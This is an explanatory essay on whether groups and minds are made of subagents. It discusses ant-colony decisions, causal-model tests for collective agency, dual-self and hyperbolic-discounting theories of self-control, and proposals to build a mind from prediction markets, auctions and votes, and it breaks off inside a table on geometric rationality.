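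A simplified version of this rule shows why a decoy has so little effect on a colony's choice between two nests. Suppose scouts visit nests at random and accept nest A half the time, nest B half the time and the decoy a quarter of the time. Without the decoy, half the scouts settle on A and half on B. With it, 40% settle on A, 40% on B and 20% on the decoy. The decoy draws equally from A and B because no scout has compared it with B and seen how much better B is. A lone ant that visits all three nests can make that comparison.

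*Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) examines another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, whose workers differ in how good an option must be before they accept it. Each worker gives only a yes or a no, but a better option gets more acceptances, so the colony picks it by something like a majority vote. Yamamoto and Hasegawa note that a neuron can also give only a yes or a no. If they are right, a brain could make consistent choices in the same way, even though none of its neurons compares the options.

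### Colonies that are less consistent

Recruitment has a drawback, which is that ants follow other ants. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* argues that any group that chooses this way will look irrational under some conditions. The feedback strength most likely to lead the group to the best option depends on the number of options, so adding one can change the group's preference among the others. On this view, earlier experiments showed only that colonies are consistent in some situations. The even split in Edwards and Pratt's experiment may have been one of them. If A and B attract scouts equally, following other ants amplifies any chance lead but favours neither nest on average, with or without a decoy. A fairer test of this objection would use two nests, one moderately better than the other.

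The same paper cites experiments in which a slime mould, a single giant cell, changed its preference between two foods when it had more options, so having many members doesn't seem to be the problem.

Colonies can also be consistent and still choose badly. In an experiment by Sasaki and Pratt, which National Geographic reported in 2013, colonies chose better than lone ants when two nests were close in quality, but worse when one nest was clearly superior. This is probably because a few scouts that settle too early on the worse nest can bring others with them. But colonies manage their time well. People tend to agonise over near-equal options, where a mistake matters least. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, published in 2026, notes that lone ants also take longer when two nests are similar, whereas colonies take less time.

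In another study, described in Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*, Sasaki and Pratt let 54 colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* choose between small entrances and dark interiors, and the weight the colonies gave to each changed with experience. This need not be inconsistent, since a person who learns that one feature of a house is more informative than another should also start to weigh them differently. But predicting a colony's choice requires knowing its history as well as its options.

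### A simpler model with one decision-maker

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test that covers any kind of intervention on a group, including decoys. It compares two causal models of the same situation. A causal model specifies what depends on what, so one can change part of it and calculate what follows. The detailed model has a separate decision for each member, and the simpler one replaces the members with a single rational decision-maker. A dictionary translates outcomes and interventions in the detailed model into those in the simpler one. The group is a collective agent if both models give the same answer under every intervention and when there is none.

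The decision-maker in the simpler model has a policy, a rule for turning what it observes into what it does. It is an agent with a certain utility function if, however circumstances change, it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility. It is a non-trivial agent if it also adopts different policies in at least two sets of circumstances. This second requirement deals with the triviality problem, that a constant utility function fits anything. A plain thermostat doesn't meet the requirement. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would rewire the thermostat.

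Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member sticks to one policy whatever else changes and the simpler model of the group keeps all the information about what the group observes. If no member ever responds differently to the same observations, the group can't either, so its policy never changes. The second condition is needed because a model that leaves out information can make a fixed policy look flexible. Suppose a doorman always admits members and always turns away everyone else. If a model records only "visitors", he seems to become stricter on days when more non-members turn up.

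The theorem implies that an ant colony is not a non-trivial agent, however well it chooses nests, if every ant keeps the same standards for life and the model treats the nests as things the colony observes. The finding that colonies change their priorities with experience is therefore better evidence of agency, in this sense, than the decoy experiments are. But a sceptic could count past experience as one more observation that feeds into a fixed policy. Whether a colony qualifies as an agent depends partly on how one distinguishes what a system observes from the circumstances it is in.

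### A learner whose parts don't want the reward

Many programs that learn from reward have two parts. The critic tries only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries only to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither is trying to get the reward. An earlier method for working out a system's incentives, applied to each part separately, implied that neither had any reason to influence the world, even though the program as a whole does influence it to get reward.

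Suppose the left button produces a reward 20% of the time and the right button 70%. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 and 0.7, so the actor presses the right button. If somebody swaps the buttons' wiring, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor presses the left one. A simpler model, with one agent that maximises expected reward, correctly predicts which button is pressed in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any reward probabilities, so the actor and the critic together are an agent with a goal that neither has.

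The proof covers changes to the world and to the action, but the dictionary has no entry for tampering with the critic. If somebody forced the critic to predict 0.9 for the worse button, the actor would press it, and we could not explain why by modelling the two as a single reward-seeker. The result also assumes the critic has already learned to predict accurately, so a program partway through training may behave less like one agent.

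A group whose members share a goal can still fail the test. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, gets 1 if both choose 0, and gets nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both. If each agent instead assumed that the other would adapt, both would choose 1, and the pair would pass. So whether a group is a collective agent can depend on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want.

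### Five countries voting on pollution

Outside such small examples, the two models will rarely match exactly, but one can measure how close they come. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country having between 99 and 412. Every country chooses how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is her own country's pollution and Q is the world's. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. She benefits from some pollution at home, because it comes with production, but the benefit tails off, and she suffers from the world total. The researchers intervened by reducing the citizens' liking for pollution (a), as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the levels at which no country's decision would change given what the others were doing.

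The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to translate changes in the citizens' tastes into changes in their countries' tastes, then tested the simpler model on 500 new interventions. The baseline was a forecast that ignored the interventions. The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries, under three ways of deciding.

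| | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions, and the country adopts the level of pollution that maximises the total reported utility. Money payments give every citizen an incentive to report honestly. The sum of utility functions of the form above has the same form, so each country maximises a utility function of the kind the model assumes, which is a Harsanyi sum with equal weights. The simpler model is exact, so the small remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

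Under median voting, each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Each citizen's preferred level falls linearly as world pollution rises, more steeply for some citizens than for others. An intervention can change which citizen is the median, and with it the slope of the country's response, but the model assumes that this slope is fixed. This probably explains some of the additional error, which is still small.

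The error is enormous when one citizen drawn at random decides for each country. Each country then acts exactly like an agent, namely the citizen drawn, but the model has no information about who that will be. Setting aside the harm from world pollution, two citizens of the same country can prefer pollution levels that differ by a factor of more than three. The interventions lower a citizen's liking for pollution by at most 0.1, from an average of 0.5. The draw therefore affects the outcome much more than the interventions do, and the network probably did worse than the baseline because it was fitted to some of this random variation. If the same citizen stayed in charge for years, her country would become easy to predict as an agent, but it would pursue only her goals.

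### What a good prediction leaves open

The model assumes that a country's utility has the same form as a citizen's. This assumption is bound to suit the first rule, but Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit others. A country might fail the test because it has no consistent goals or because its goals have a different form. Kirman made the same complaint about economic models with a single consumer.

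The baseline is also easy to beat, because any forecast that took some account of the interventions should improve on one that ignored them. A harder test would compare the model with a second neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' tastes, without attributing wants to countries. If that network did just as well, the 95.0% would show that pollution is predictable under this rule, but not that attributing wants to countries helps to predict it. The simpler model also doesn't spare its user from studying the citizens, since its network needs to know how the tastes of all 1,000 have changed. The model would be more useful for questions about the countries themselves, such as how one would react if another cut its pollution.

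Jørgensen and colleagues treat the group as a black box and don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. List and Pettit would also ask whether something inside the group represents the world and something else motivates it. In the simulated countries, the only candidates for these roles are the citizens' preferences and the voting rule. Ant colonies have a better candidate for representing the world, because the number of ants gathered in a nest works as a running estimate of the nest's quality, and the colony moves when that number is high enough.

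## A person with conflicting motives

Just as the many members of an ant colony or a country might make up one decision-maker, one person might contain several. Suppose Nina sets her alarm for six so that she can run before work. At six she switches it off and goes back to sleep, and at nine she is annoyed with herself. She learned nothing overnight that would explain the change, since she already knew the bed would be warm. People naturally say that part of her wanted to run and part of her wanted to sleep. Are these parts subagents with goals of their own, or did Nina just have one reason to run and another to sleep?

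### Plato's thirsty man

Plato argued in *The Republic* that such conflicts prove the soul has distinct parts. His premise is that one thing cannot act in opposite ways at the same time, in the same part of itself and towards the same object. A spinning top is consistent with this, because its rim moves while its axis stays still. When a thirsty man refuses to drink, something draws him to the water and something holds him back, so by the premise his soul must have at least two parts, which Plato calls appetite and reason. He adds a third part, spirit, to account for people who get angry at their own desires, and he matches the three parts with the three classes of his ideal city.

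The argument doesn't show that the parts are anything like citizens. The walker with the umbrella wanted both to stay dry and to have her hands free, and a single utility function gave each want a weight. Opposed motives require two parts only if a motive is itself a way of acting, like pulling or pushing, rather than a consideration that one agent weighs. Plato's premise also applies only if Nina still wanted to run while she was reaching for the alarm. If at midnight she wanted only to run, and at six only to sleep, she changed her mind.

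### Planner and doers

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described people whose preferences change predictably over time, and who therefore limit their later choices in advance. Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, wanted to model people who have conflicting preferences at a single moment. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) argued that nothing in Strotz's model gives an earlier preference more authority than a later one. If a man shopping at three prefers fish for dinner but knows he will prefer meat by dinner time, it is unclear why he should buy the fish. Nina's case is different because she herself thinks her plan was right and her lie-in was a lapse.

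Thaler and Shefrin divide a person into one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares about nothing else. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend the lot. The planner cares how all the doers fare over a lifetime but controls no spending directly. It can impose rules that limit a doer's options, for instance by buying an annuity or refusing ever to borrow. Or it can make a doer feel guilty, which restrains the doer but also spoils some of its enjoyment. If Nina puts the alarm clock on the far side of the room, she is using a rule, and if she pictures her friends already out running, she is using guilt. (A committee whose members all had vetoes would either never have set the alarm or never have switched it off.)

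Shefrin and Thaler compare this person to a bank whose owner hires someone to approve loans. The owner may replace interviews with a scoring formula even if the employee judges borrowers just as well, because an employee who doesn't keep the profits may get careless. The theory explains some habits that otherwise look odd. For many years, people saved in Christmas clubs that paid no interest. Students turned down subsidised 3% loans that they could have put in a savings account at a profit. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a large bonus payable as soon as they graduated. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed the planner-doer model among Thaler's contributions when he won the economics prize.

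### The cost of restraint

*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Levine and Fudenberg, 2006) offers a more general version. A patient self faces a new impatient self in each period. Both enjoy the same things in the present, but only the patient self cares about the future. The patient self moves first and can change what the impatient self wants, though doing so reduces their present enjoyment. The impatient self then acts.

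Suppose staying in bed is worth 10 to Nina now, while getting up is worth 4 now and 9 later. Getting up is better overall, by 13 to 10, but she has to resist an extra 6 of immediate pleasure. If the effort of resisting subtracts a third of that 6 from the value of getting up, getting up is worth 11 and she does it. If it subtracts two thirds of the 6, getting up is worth only 9 and she stays in bed. The model also predicts that even in the first case, where she would get up anyway, she would give up as much as 2 to have a friend drag her out of bed, because she would then have nothing to resist.

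Distraction seems to make temptation harder to resist. In a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, people memorising a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people memorising a two-digit number.

Levine and Fudenberg prove that the game between the selves has the same solution as a problem with only one decision-maker, who maximises present and future enjoyment minus the unpleasantness of restraint. They accept that one can read the model as describing a single self with two interacting subsystems. Explaining Nina's behaviour therefore doesn't require a separate impatient self, since a single Nina who found it unpleasant to resist temptation would do exactly the same things.

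It is also unclear how long an impatient self lasts. If it cares only about the current period, and a period is one minute, an extra hour in bed tempts it no more than an extra minute. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that the standard model's predictions depend too heavily on such details, and that the problem disappears if the impatient self cares a little about what comes next.

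### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie does without a planner. On his account, the conflict comes from the way people discount delayed rewards. Alice and Bob, the robot's owners, each had a constant yearly discount factor. Ainslie thinks that value instead falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, roughly according to the hyperbolic formula

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

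where k measures impatience. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, work through an example with k = 0.003 and delays in days. Suppose that once a year, for three years, Nina can either take $500 at once or wait a year for $1,000. This is what each option is worth to her today:

| | $500 at once | $1,000 a year later |
|---|---|---|
| This year's choice | 500.00 | 477.33 |
| Next year's choice | 238.66 | 313.48 |
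| The choice after that | 156.74 | 233.37 |
| All three together | 895.40 | 1,024.18 |

This year she takes the $500. She would like to wait next year, because 313 is more than 239. But next year the choice will look the way this year's does now, and she will take the $500 again. With these numbers, her preference reverses about 32 days before the $500 is available. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* describes a drinker whose preference reverses within a day. In the morning he plans a productive evening, but in the afternoon he prefers to drink.

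If Nina had to make all three choices together, she would wait, because waiting has the higher value in the bottom row. Taking the $500 is better by about 23 in the first choice, but waiting is better by about 151 in the other two combined. With a constant yearly discount factor, her preference would not reverse, and making the choices together would not change it, because the same option would be better by the same proportion in every row.

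Ainslie proposes that people can bundle their choices without anyone forcing them to, by treating each choice as a sign of what they will do later. If Nina sleeps in today, she has reason to expect that she will sleep in tomorrow, so this morning's decision puts all her future runs at stake. She doesn't have to be certain of this. In the example with money, she should wait if doing so raises the chance that she will wait on both later occasions by more than about 15 percentage points.

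Ainslie describes this as bargaining between successive selves, who are in something like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Today's Nina would most like to sleep in while all the later Ninas get up, but if she sleeps in, they have less reason to get up. The bargain is fragile because she can always decide that rain makes today an exception. Michael Bratman has objected that a choice can be evidence of later choices without helping to cause them. This is a good objection if today's choice is only evidence, but getting up may also form a habit, which would make it easier to get up tomorrow.

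In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie (2012) says that this process requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. He also says that it prevents us from predicting a unique preference from a person's incentives. If Nina expects to keep getting up, she has a lot to lose by sleeping in, but if she expects to fail, she has little to lose. Two people with the same tastes and the same k may therefore behave differently, and to predict what each will do, we need to know that person's record and how they interpret it.

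Stein and Madden tested bundling on 252 people online, using imaginary money. Excluding 30 who failed attention checks, the average participant would wait about 266 days for $1,000 instead of taking $500 now. When both sums came in three instalments, the average wait rose to 443 days for each instalment, and with nine instalments it rose to 715. Starting from the 266 days, the formula predicts about 410 and 650, which is close to these averages, but individual results often differed greatly from what the formula predicted for each person.

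That experiment settled every instalment with one choice, so it tested the discount curve and not the bargaining. Two other studies come closer to testing the bargaining. According to *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a review of such experiments, the researchers told some participants only that their first choice would usually predict their later ones. These participants became more patient, though less so than those whose first choice was binding. Stein and Madden add that in one of the two studies, the suggestion did not significantly affect choices about money, in the statistical sense.

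Even a clear reversal would not show that Nina has several selves. Averaging patient and impatient members produces the same kind of curve, so we can't tell from her choices alone whether she is one hyperbolic discounter or a mixture of steadier ones.

### How many selves can explain anything?

Theories of selves, too, should rule out some behaviour. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider a person who has several rankings of the options and follows one of them in each choice. In an example they take from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits, but these two together do:

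- Steak, then chicken, then frog's legs.
- Frog's legs, then chicken, then steak.

The first explains the steak and the second explains the chicken. But because they are opposites, they could also have explained almost any other choices, including either choice from any two dishes. There are 24 possible patterns of choice from menus of two or three of these dishes. Only six fit a single ranking, but each of the 24 fits some pair of rankings. So no pattern of choice among three dishes could refute a theory that gives people two selves without specifying their tastes.

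With four dishes, two selves can fail. Suppose the restaurant adds fish, and another diner chooses as follows:

| Menu | Order |
|---|---|
| Steak, chicken, frog's legs, fish | Steak |
| Steak, chicken, frog's legs | Chicken |
| Steak, frog's legs, fish | Frog's legs |
| Steak, fish, chicken | Fish |

Whichever self chose from the full menu likes steak best and would have ordered it every time. The other self would have to have made the choices in the remaining rows, which would require a circular ranking, with chicken above frog's legs, frog's legs above fish, and fish above chicken.

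Three selves are enough for this diner and for any other with four dishes. Kalai and colleagues prove that the number of rankings needed is at most one fewer than the number of options. The argument starts with any dish that the diner doesn't order from the full menu, such as chicken. Each of the other dishes gets a self that ranks it first and chicken second. If she orders steak, frog's legs or fish, that dish's self explains the choice. If she orders chicken, at least one other dish must be missing from the menu, and the missing dish's self explains the choice because chicken is its second favorite.

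Explaining someone's choices with only a few selves is a much stronger claim when the menu is long. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options grows, the share of choice patterns that need the maximum number of rankings approaches 100%, so it would be a real discovery if two selves explained someone's choices among 50 dishes.

Counting rankings can still mislead. The first diner may have one set of tastes and take frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, where the steak is probably good too. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine is following one simple rule, but explaining her choices takes three rankings for a list of eight wines and four for a list of sixteen.

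People with mixed motives also compromise, so that a choice may reflect all the selves at once. If each self always had the same weight, the result would be a single utility function, as it was for the robot with fixed weights. Theories of compromise therefore let the selves' influence depend on the options. Suppose the first diner has two parts, and each part's weight is the gap between its utilities for the best and worst dishes on the menu:

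| Utility for | Steak | Chicken | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part that cares about health | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The part that cares about taste | 5 | 4 | 0 |

When the menu has only steak and chicken, the weights are 2 and 1, and chicken wins by 8 to 5. Adding frog's legs to the menu raises the second weight to 5, because the part that cares about taste hates them, and steak then beats chicken by 25 to 24.

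*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even when a theory fully specifies the rule for combining the selves, typically no pattern of choices could refute it unless it also limits the number of selves. An earlier version (Ambrus and Rozen, 2008) measures irrationality by counting "mistakes", choices that violate a consistency condition any single ranking satisfies. Under one further assumption about the rule, at most five selves per mistake are generally enough to account for the choices.

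The planner-doer and dual-self models avoid this problem because they specify how many kinds of self there are and what each kind wants. They would lose that advantage if their supporters could add a self whenever a prediction failed.

### Are the parts simpler than the person?

Another objection is that subagents explain nothing if they are as clever as the person they belong to. If we say Nina can plan because she has a planner inside her, we still have to explain how that planner plans, and a second planner inside the first would need the same explanation. Philosophers call such an inner person a homunculus.

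Dennett replied in *Brainstorms* (1978) that homunculi are harmless if each is less capable than the whole it helps to explain. We can then divide each into simpler parts until a plain mechanism could replace each part. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, built a theory of the mind on this idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). When a child stacks blocks, a process that Minsky calls Builder relies on simpler processes that find a block, pick it up and put it down, none of which has a concept of a tower. Minsky calls these processes "agents", but most of them are too simple to have beliefs or goals in the sense that matters here.

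Minsky's processes can also conflict. Builder adds blocks and Wrecker knocks them down. If neither wins, the conflict weakens the larger process of playing that both belong to, and the child may go off to eat or sleep instead. Minsky also describes getting sleepy while working on a problem and imagining that a rival was about to solve it. This made him angry enough to keep working, even though the problem had never interested the rival. He had used one simple process, anger, to hold off another, sleepiness, and Nina might try the same at six in the morning.

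Thaler and Shefrin's doers pass Dennett's test, since each wants one thing and foresees nothing. The planner fails it because it has all of the person's foresight. Their model can therefore explain why Nina breaks her plans but not how she makes them. Similarly, we can explain a strike by what the workers and managers want without explaining how people come to want things. The objection has more force against Ainslie's successive selves, each of whom is the whole of Nina at one moment. It may be simpler to say that she is one agent whose preferences change with the time of day.

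### Evidence from the brain

Two selves would be more than a figure of speech if the brain had one system for valuing immediate rewards and another for later ones. Levine and Fudenberg cite brain scans that Samuel McClure and colleagues published in 2004. Participants chose between smaller gift certificates sooner and larger ones later. Several regions associated with emotion and reward were more active when one of the certificates was available that day, while parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delays.

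However, people value immediate rewards more highly, so a region that only tracked value would also respond more strongly to them. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this by estimating each participant's own discount curve. In several of the same regions, activity followed the value the person placed on a delayed reward, as expected if a single system valued both immediate and delayed rewards. In a later study, they moved both rewards 60 days into the future. Participants did not become more patient, which is also a problem for the hyperbolic formula because it predicts they would.

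Jamison and Wegener (2010) take the opposite view in *Multiple selves in intertemporal choice*. They propose that people treat their future selves as literally separate persons, and point out that people use similar brain systems to imagine their own future and to think about other people's minds. Nina may therefore think about tomorrow's Nina much as she thinks about a friend. But tomorrow's Nina is not there to bargain with, so today's Nina has to imagine both sides.

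In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues went beyond scans and used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt part of the left prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. This is hard to explain if the pulses put a more impatient self, with its own tastes, in charge. It fits better if a single system values both rewards and a separate process helps people resist the immediate one. That is close to the one-person form of Levine and Fudenberg's model. If Nina's brain works this way, she may have valued the run more than the lie-in even as she switched off the alarm.

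## A proposed mind that runs on markets, auctions and votes

If Nina has a single system for valuing rewards, her struggle with the alarm clock doesn't require subagents. The AI researcher Richard Ngo looks for them anyway, because he expects one theory to describe the parts of a person, whole people, companies and countries. In 2025 he proposed what he calls coalitional agency, the idea that agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, which consist of smaller subagents, and so on.

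Ngo defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, so the number of subagents depends on how much consistency one requires. A strict standard gives small clusters, such as someone's beliefs and desires about a single object, while a loose one allows clusters as large as an ideology.

### The trouble with adding up utilities

Harsanyi's theorem implies that two utility maximisers who merge into a third should make it maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo thinks such sums are too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob value cake linearly, so that each extra cake is worth as much to them as the last. The merged agent gives every cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so a tiny bribe could make it give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose weight is larger,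 but the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

One critic replied that linear tastes cause no trouble if cakes cost different amounts to provide. Suppose the pair spends $12 a day on cakes. On half the days a cake costs $1 for Alice and $2 for Bob, and on the other half the costs are reversed. If they always split the money equally, each averages 4.5 cakes a day. An agent that weights them equally spends all the money on whoever is cheaper that day, so each averages six. Diminishing returns also remove the problem. The robot's two owners each valued half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, so with equal weights the robot split the cake.

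Ngo accepts these points but says the solution fails if the bargaining is even slightly imperfect. Each side has a motive to exaggerate the cost of its cakes, presumably to get a larger weight. If Alice learns that her cakes will always be the expensive ones, she will want to break the deal. Alice's friends could also sell the pair cheap pies on condition that only Alice eats them, so that Bob's money would pay for her food.

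Ngo concludes that agents who can't trust one another will prefer an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. His best-known example is letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. This protects both people, but it doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob eats only chocolate. She can cut a piece with just over half the chocolate and no vanilla, which Bob will take, and keep nearly three quarters of the cake.

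Adding up utilities can also be incentive-compatible. In the pollution simulation, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule used money payments to make it worthwhile for citizens to report their utilities honestly. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest when members have nothing like money to pay one another with.

### Beliefs from a market

In Ngo's design, the prices in an internal prediction market are the mind's beliefs. Subagents can specialise in the subjects they know best and profit by removing inconsistencies. Ngo bases this on logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the market of Kelly bettors to mathematical statements.

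Standard probability theory doesn't allow doubt about such statements. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a claim can't be less probable than one that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

In logical induction, a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process publishes more theorems every day. The traders are computer programs that see the prices and place orders, and their daily computing time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood that the published theorems still allow. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets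 the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose a theorem shows that at least one of two claims is true, but no proof will ever settle which. Shares in the claims cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader who buys ten of each pays $5 for shares that must be worth at least $10. If the prices stayed the same, she could do this every day and gain without limit at no risk, so the market would fail the criterion.

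Suppose she buys more shares the further the two prices fall short of $1 in total, and none once they reach it. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines the orders of more and more traders each day and looks for prices at which the combined trader wouldn't trade. If she were the only trader, it would have to raise the two prices until they added up to at least $1. Her profit counts as soon as the theorem appears, even if neither share ever pays out, whereas on Polymarket sets of contracts could stay cheap because buyers had to wait for their dollar.

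Traders' orders must change smoothly with prices because of statements like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". A trader who bought shares in it below 50 cents and sold them at 50 cents or more would trade at every price.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices become logically consistent in the limit. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, the market also learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7. However, the algorithm uses computing power inefficiently, has poor guarantees about how soon it will learn, and doesn't make decisions. The same researchers call it a partial solution in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

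Calling these traders subagents also overstates what they are, since one of them might buy the same share every day whatever happens. The algorithm needs a list of strategies long enough that any pattern the prices miss would be profitable for at least one of them, but the traders don't have to want money.

### Actions from an auction

Ngo suggests that subagents bid for control of the mind's actions, rather than having a prediction market choose them. His reason is that a subagent can profit by predicting any one step of a plan, but needs control of every step to carry out the plan. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses this kind of bidding in its theory of agents with limited computing power.

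The agent makes a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. It considers many hypotheses, each recommending an option and promising a reward. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose a mind chooses dinner every evening. Cooking brings a reward of 0.6, and the hypothesis that recommends it promises 0.6. A takeaway brings 0.5, but the hypothesis that recommends it promises 0.9. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 2.

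| Evening | Cooking bids | Takeaway bids | Winner | Takeaway's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Takeaway | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Takeaway | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Takeaway | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Takeaway | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Cooking | 0.5 |

Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so the takeaway will eventually have enough to win again, in case it has improved. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so bad hypotheses win less and less often. But each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so none loses its chance for good.

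Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, in the long run, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must have tested it and found that the total reward from following it falls further and further below the total it predicted. If one option is always guaranteed to bring a certain reward, and a rational agent can work this out quickly, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average.

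The theory also handles decisions that depend on what the agent itself will do. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. An agent that runs the auction learns to take the 0.5.

Ngo argues that a rational subagent never bids more than the reward it expects. One commenter replied that a subagent might overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later. A subagent also has a reason to underbid, since the cooking hypothesis could have won on the fifth evening with a bid of 0.51. The theorem's bidders follow fixed rules, so these tactics don't affect it, but we can learn little from it about subagents that use them.

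The auction also depends on a single reward from outside the mind, and it is designed around only the reward for the current decision. If Nina's parts disagree about whether a run or a lie-in is more rewarding, something else has to decide what reward the winning bidder gets.

### Values from a vote

Subagents lose money when their predictions turn out to be wrong, but there is no similar test of which values are right. Ngo therefore suggests a vote, using a method proposed in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Drawing one ballot at random has the same effect, so Ngo calls this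 random-ballot voting. Without bargaining, a delegate does best by voting for her favourite option, because her ballot matters only if it is drawn.

If voters can bargain, the lottery encourages them to compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal votes and value cake as the robot's owners did. Each expects 15 if both vote to keep the whole cake for themselves, but gets 20 if both vote to split it. Even a small party has something to offer, because any vote it switches changes the odds.

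Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between three dinners:

| Kira's credence | Moral view | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie, which she would enjoy most |
| 30% | Pigs matter too, but clams don't | Linguine with clams |
| 10% | All animals matter | Lentil curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or curry |

They think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the human-welfare delegates like the curry least and would be giving up a 40% chance of the pie, so they would want something in return, such as votes on a later decision. The opponents of pork could also threaten to vote for the curry unless some of those delegates switched from the pie to the linguine. Ngo admits that random-ballot voting is vulnerable to threats.

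A lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost nobody wants. Newberry and Ord avoid this by letting the delegates believe that chance will decide, while the option with the most votes wins. This works for imaginary delegates, but subagents that learn from experience would notice. A party with 51% of the votes would then no longer have a reason to compromise.

Things that can be divided allow a simpler method. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting charitable donations among the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to one's credence in each theory.

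Ngo suggests judging plans by how closely the probabilities of their outcomes match the subagents' votes. If the subagents split 60 to 40 between a career in music and one in medicine, the best plan has a 60% chance of leading to music and a 40% chance of leading to medicine. A mind that judged plans this way would prefer this gamble to the certainty of either career, which an expected utility maximiser would never do.

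### Giving up independence

Such a preference violates the independence axiom, under which mixing the same thing into two gambles never reverses a preference between them. Scott Garrabrant, who co-invented logical induction, thinks some agents should reject this axiom. In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and they have an 80% chance of a job offer in California.

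Garrabrant proposes ranking options by the geometric average of the members' utilities instead of the ordinary average, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* builds up an agent of this kind step by step. For two people with equal weights, multiplying their utilities gives the same ranking. Suppose California is worth 2 to Alice and 12 to Bob, and the other utilities are as follows:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
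|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
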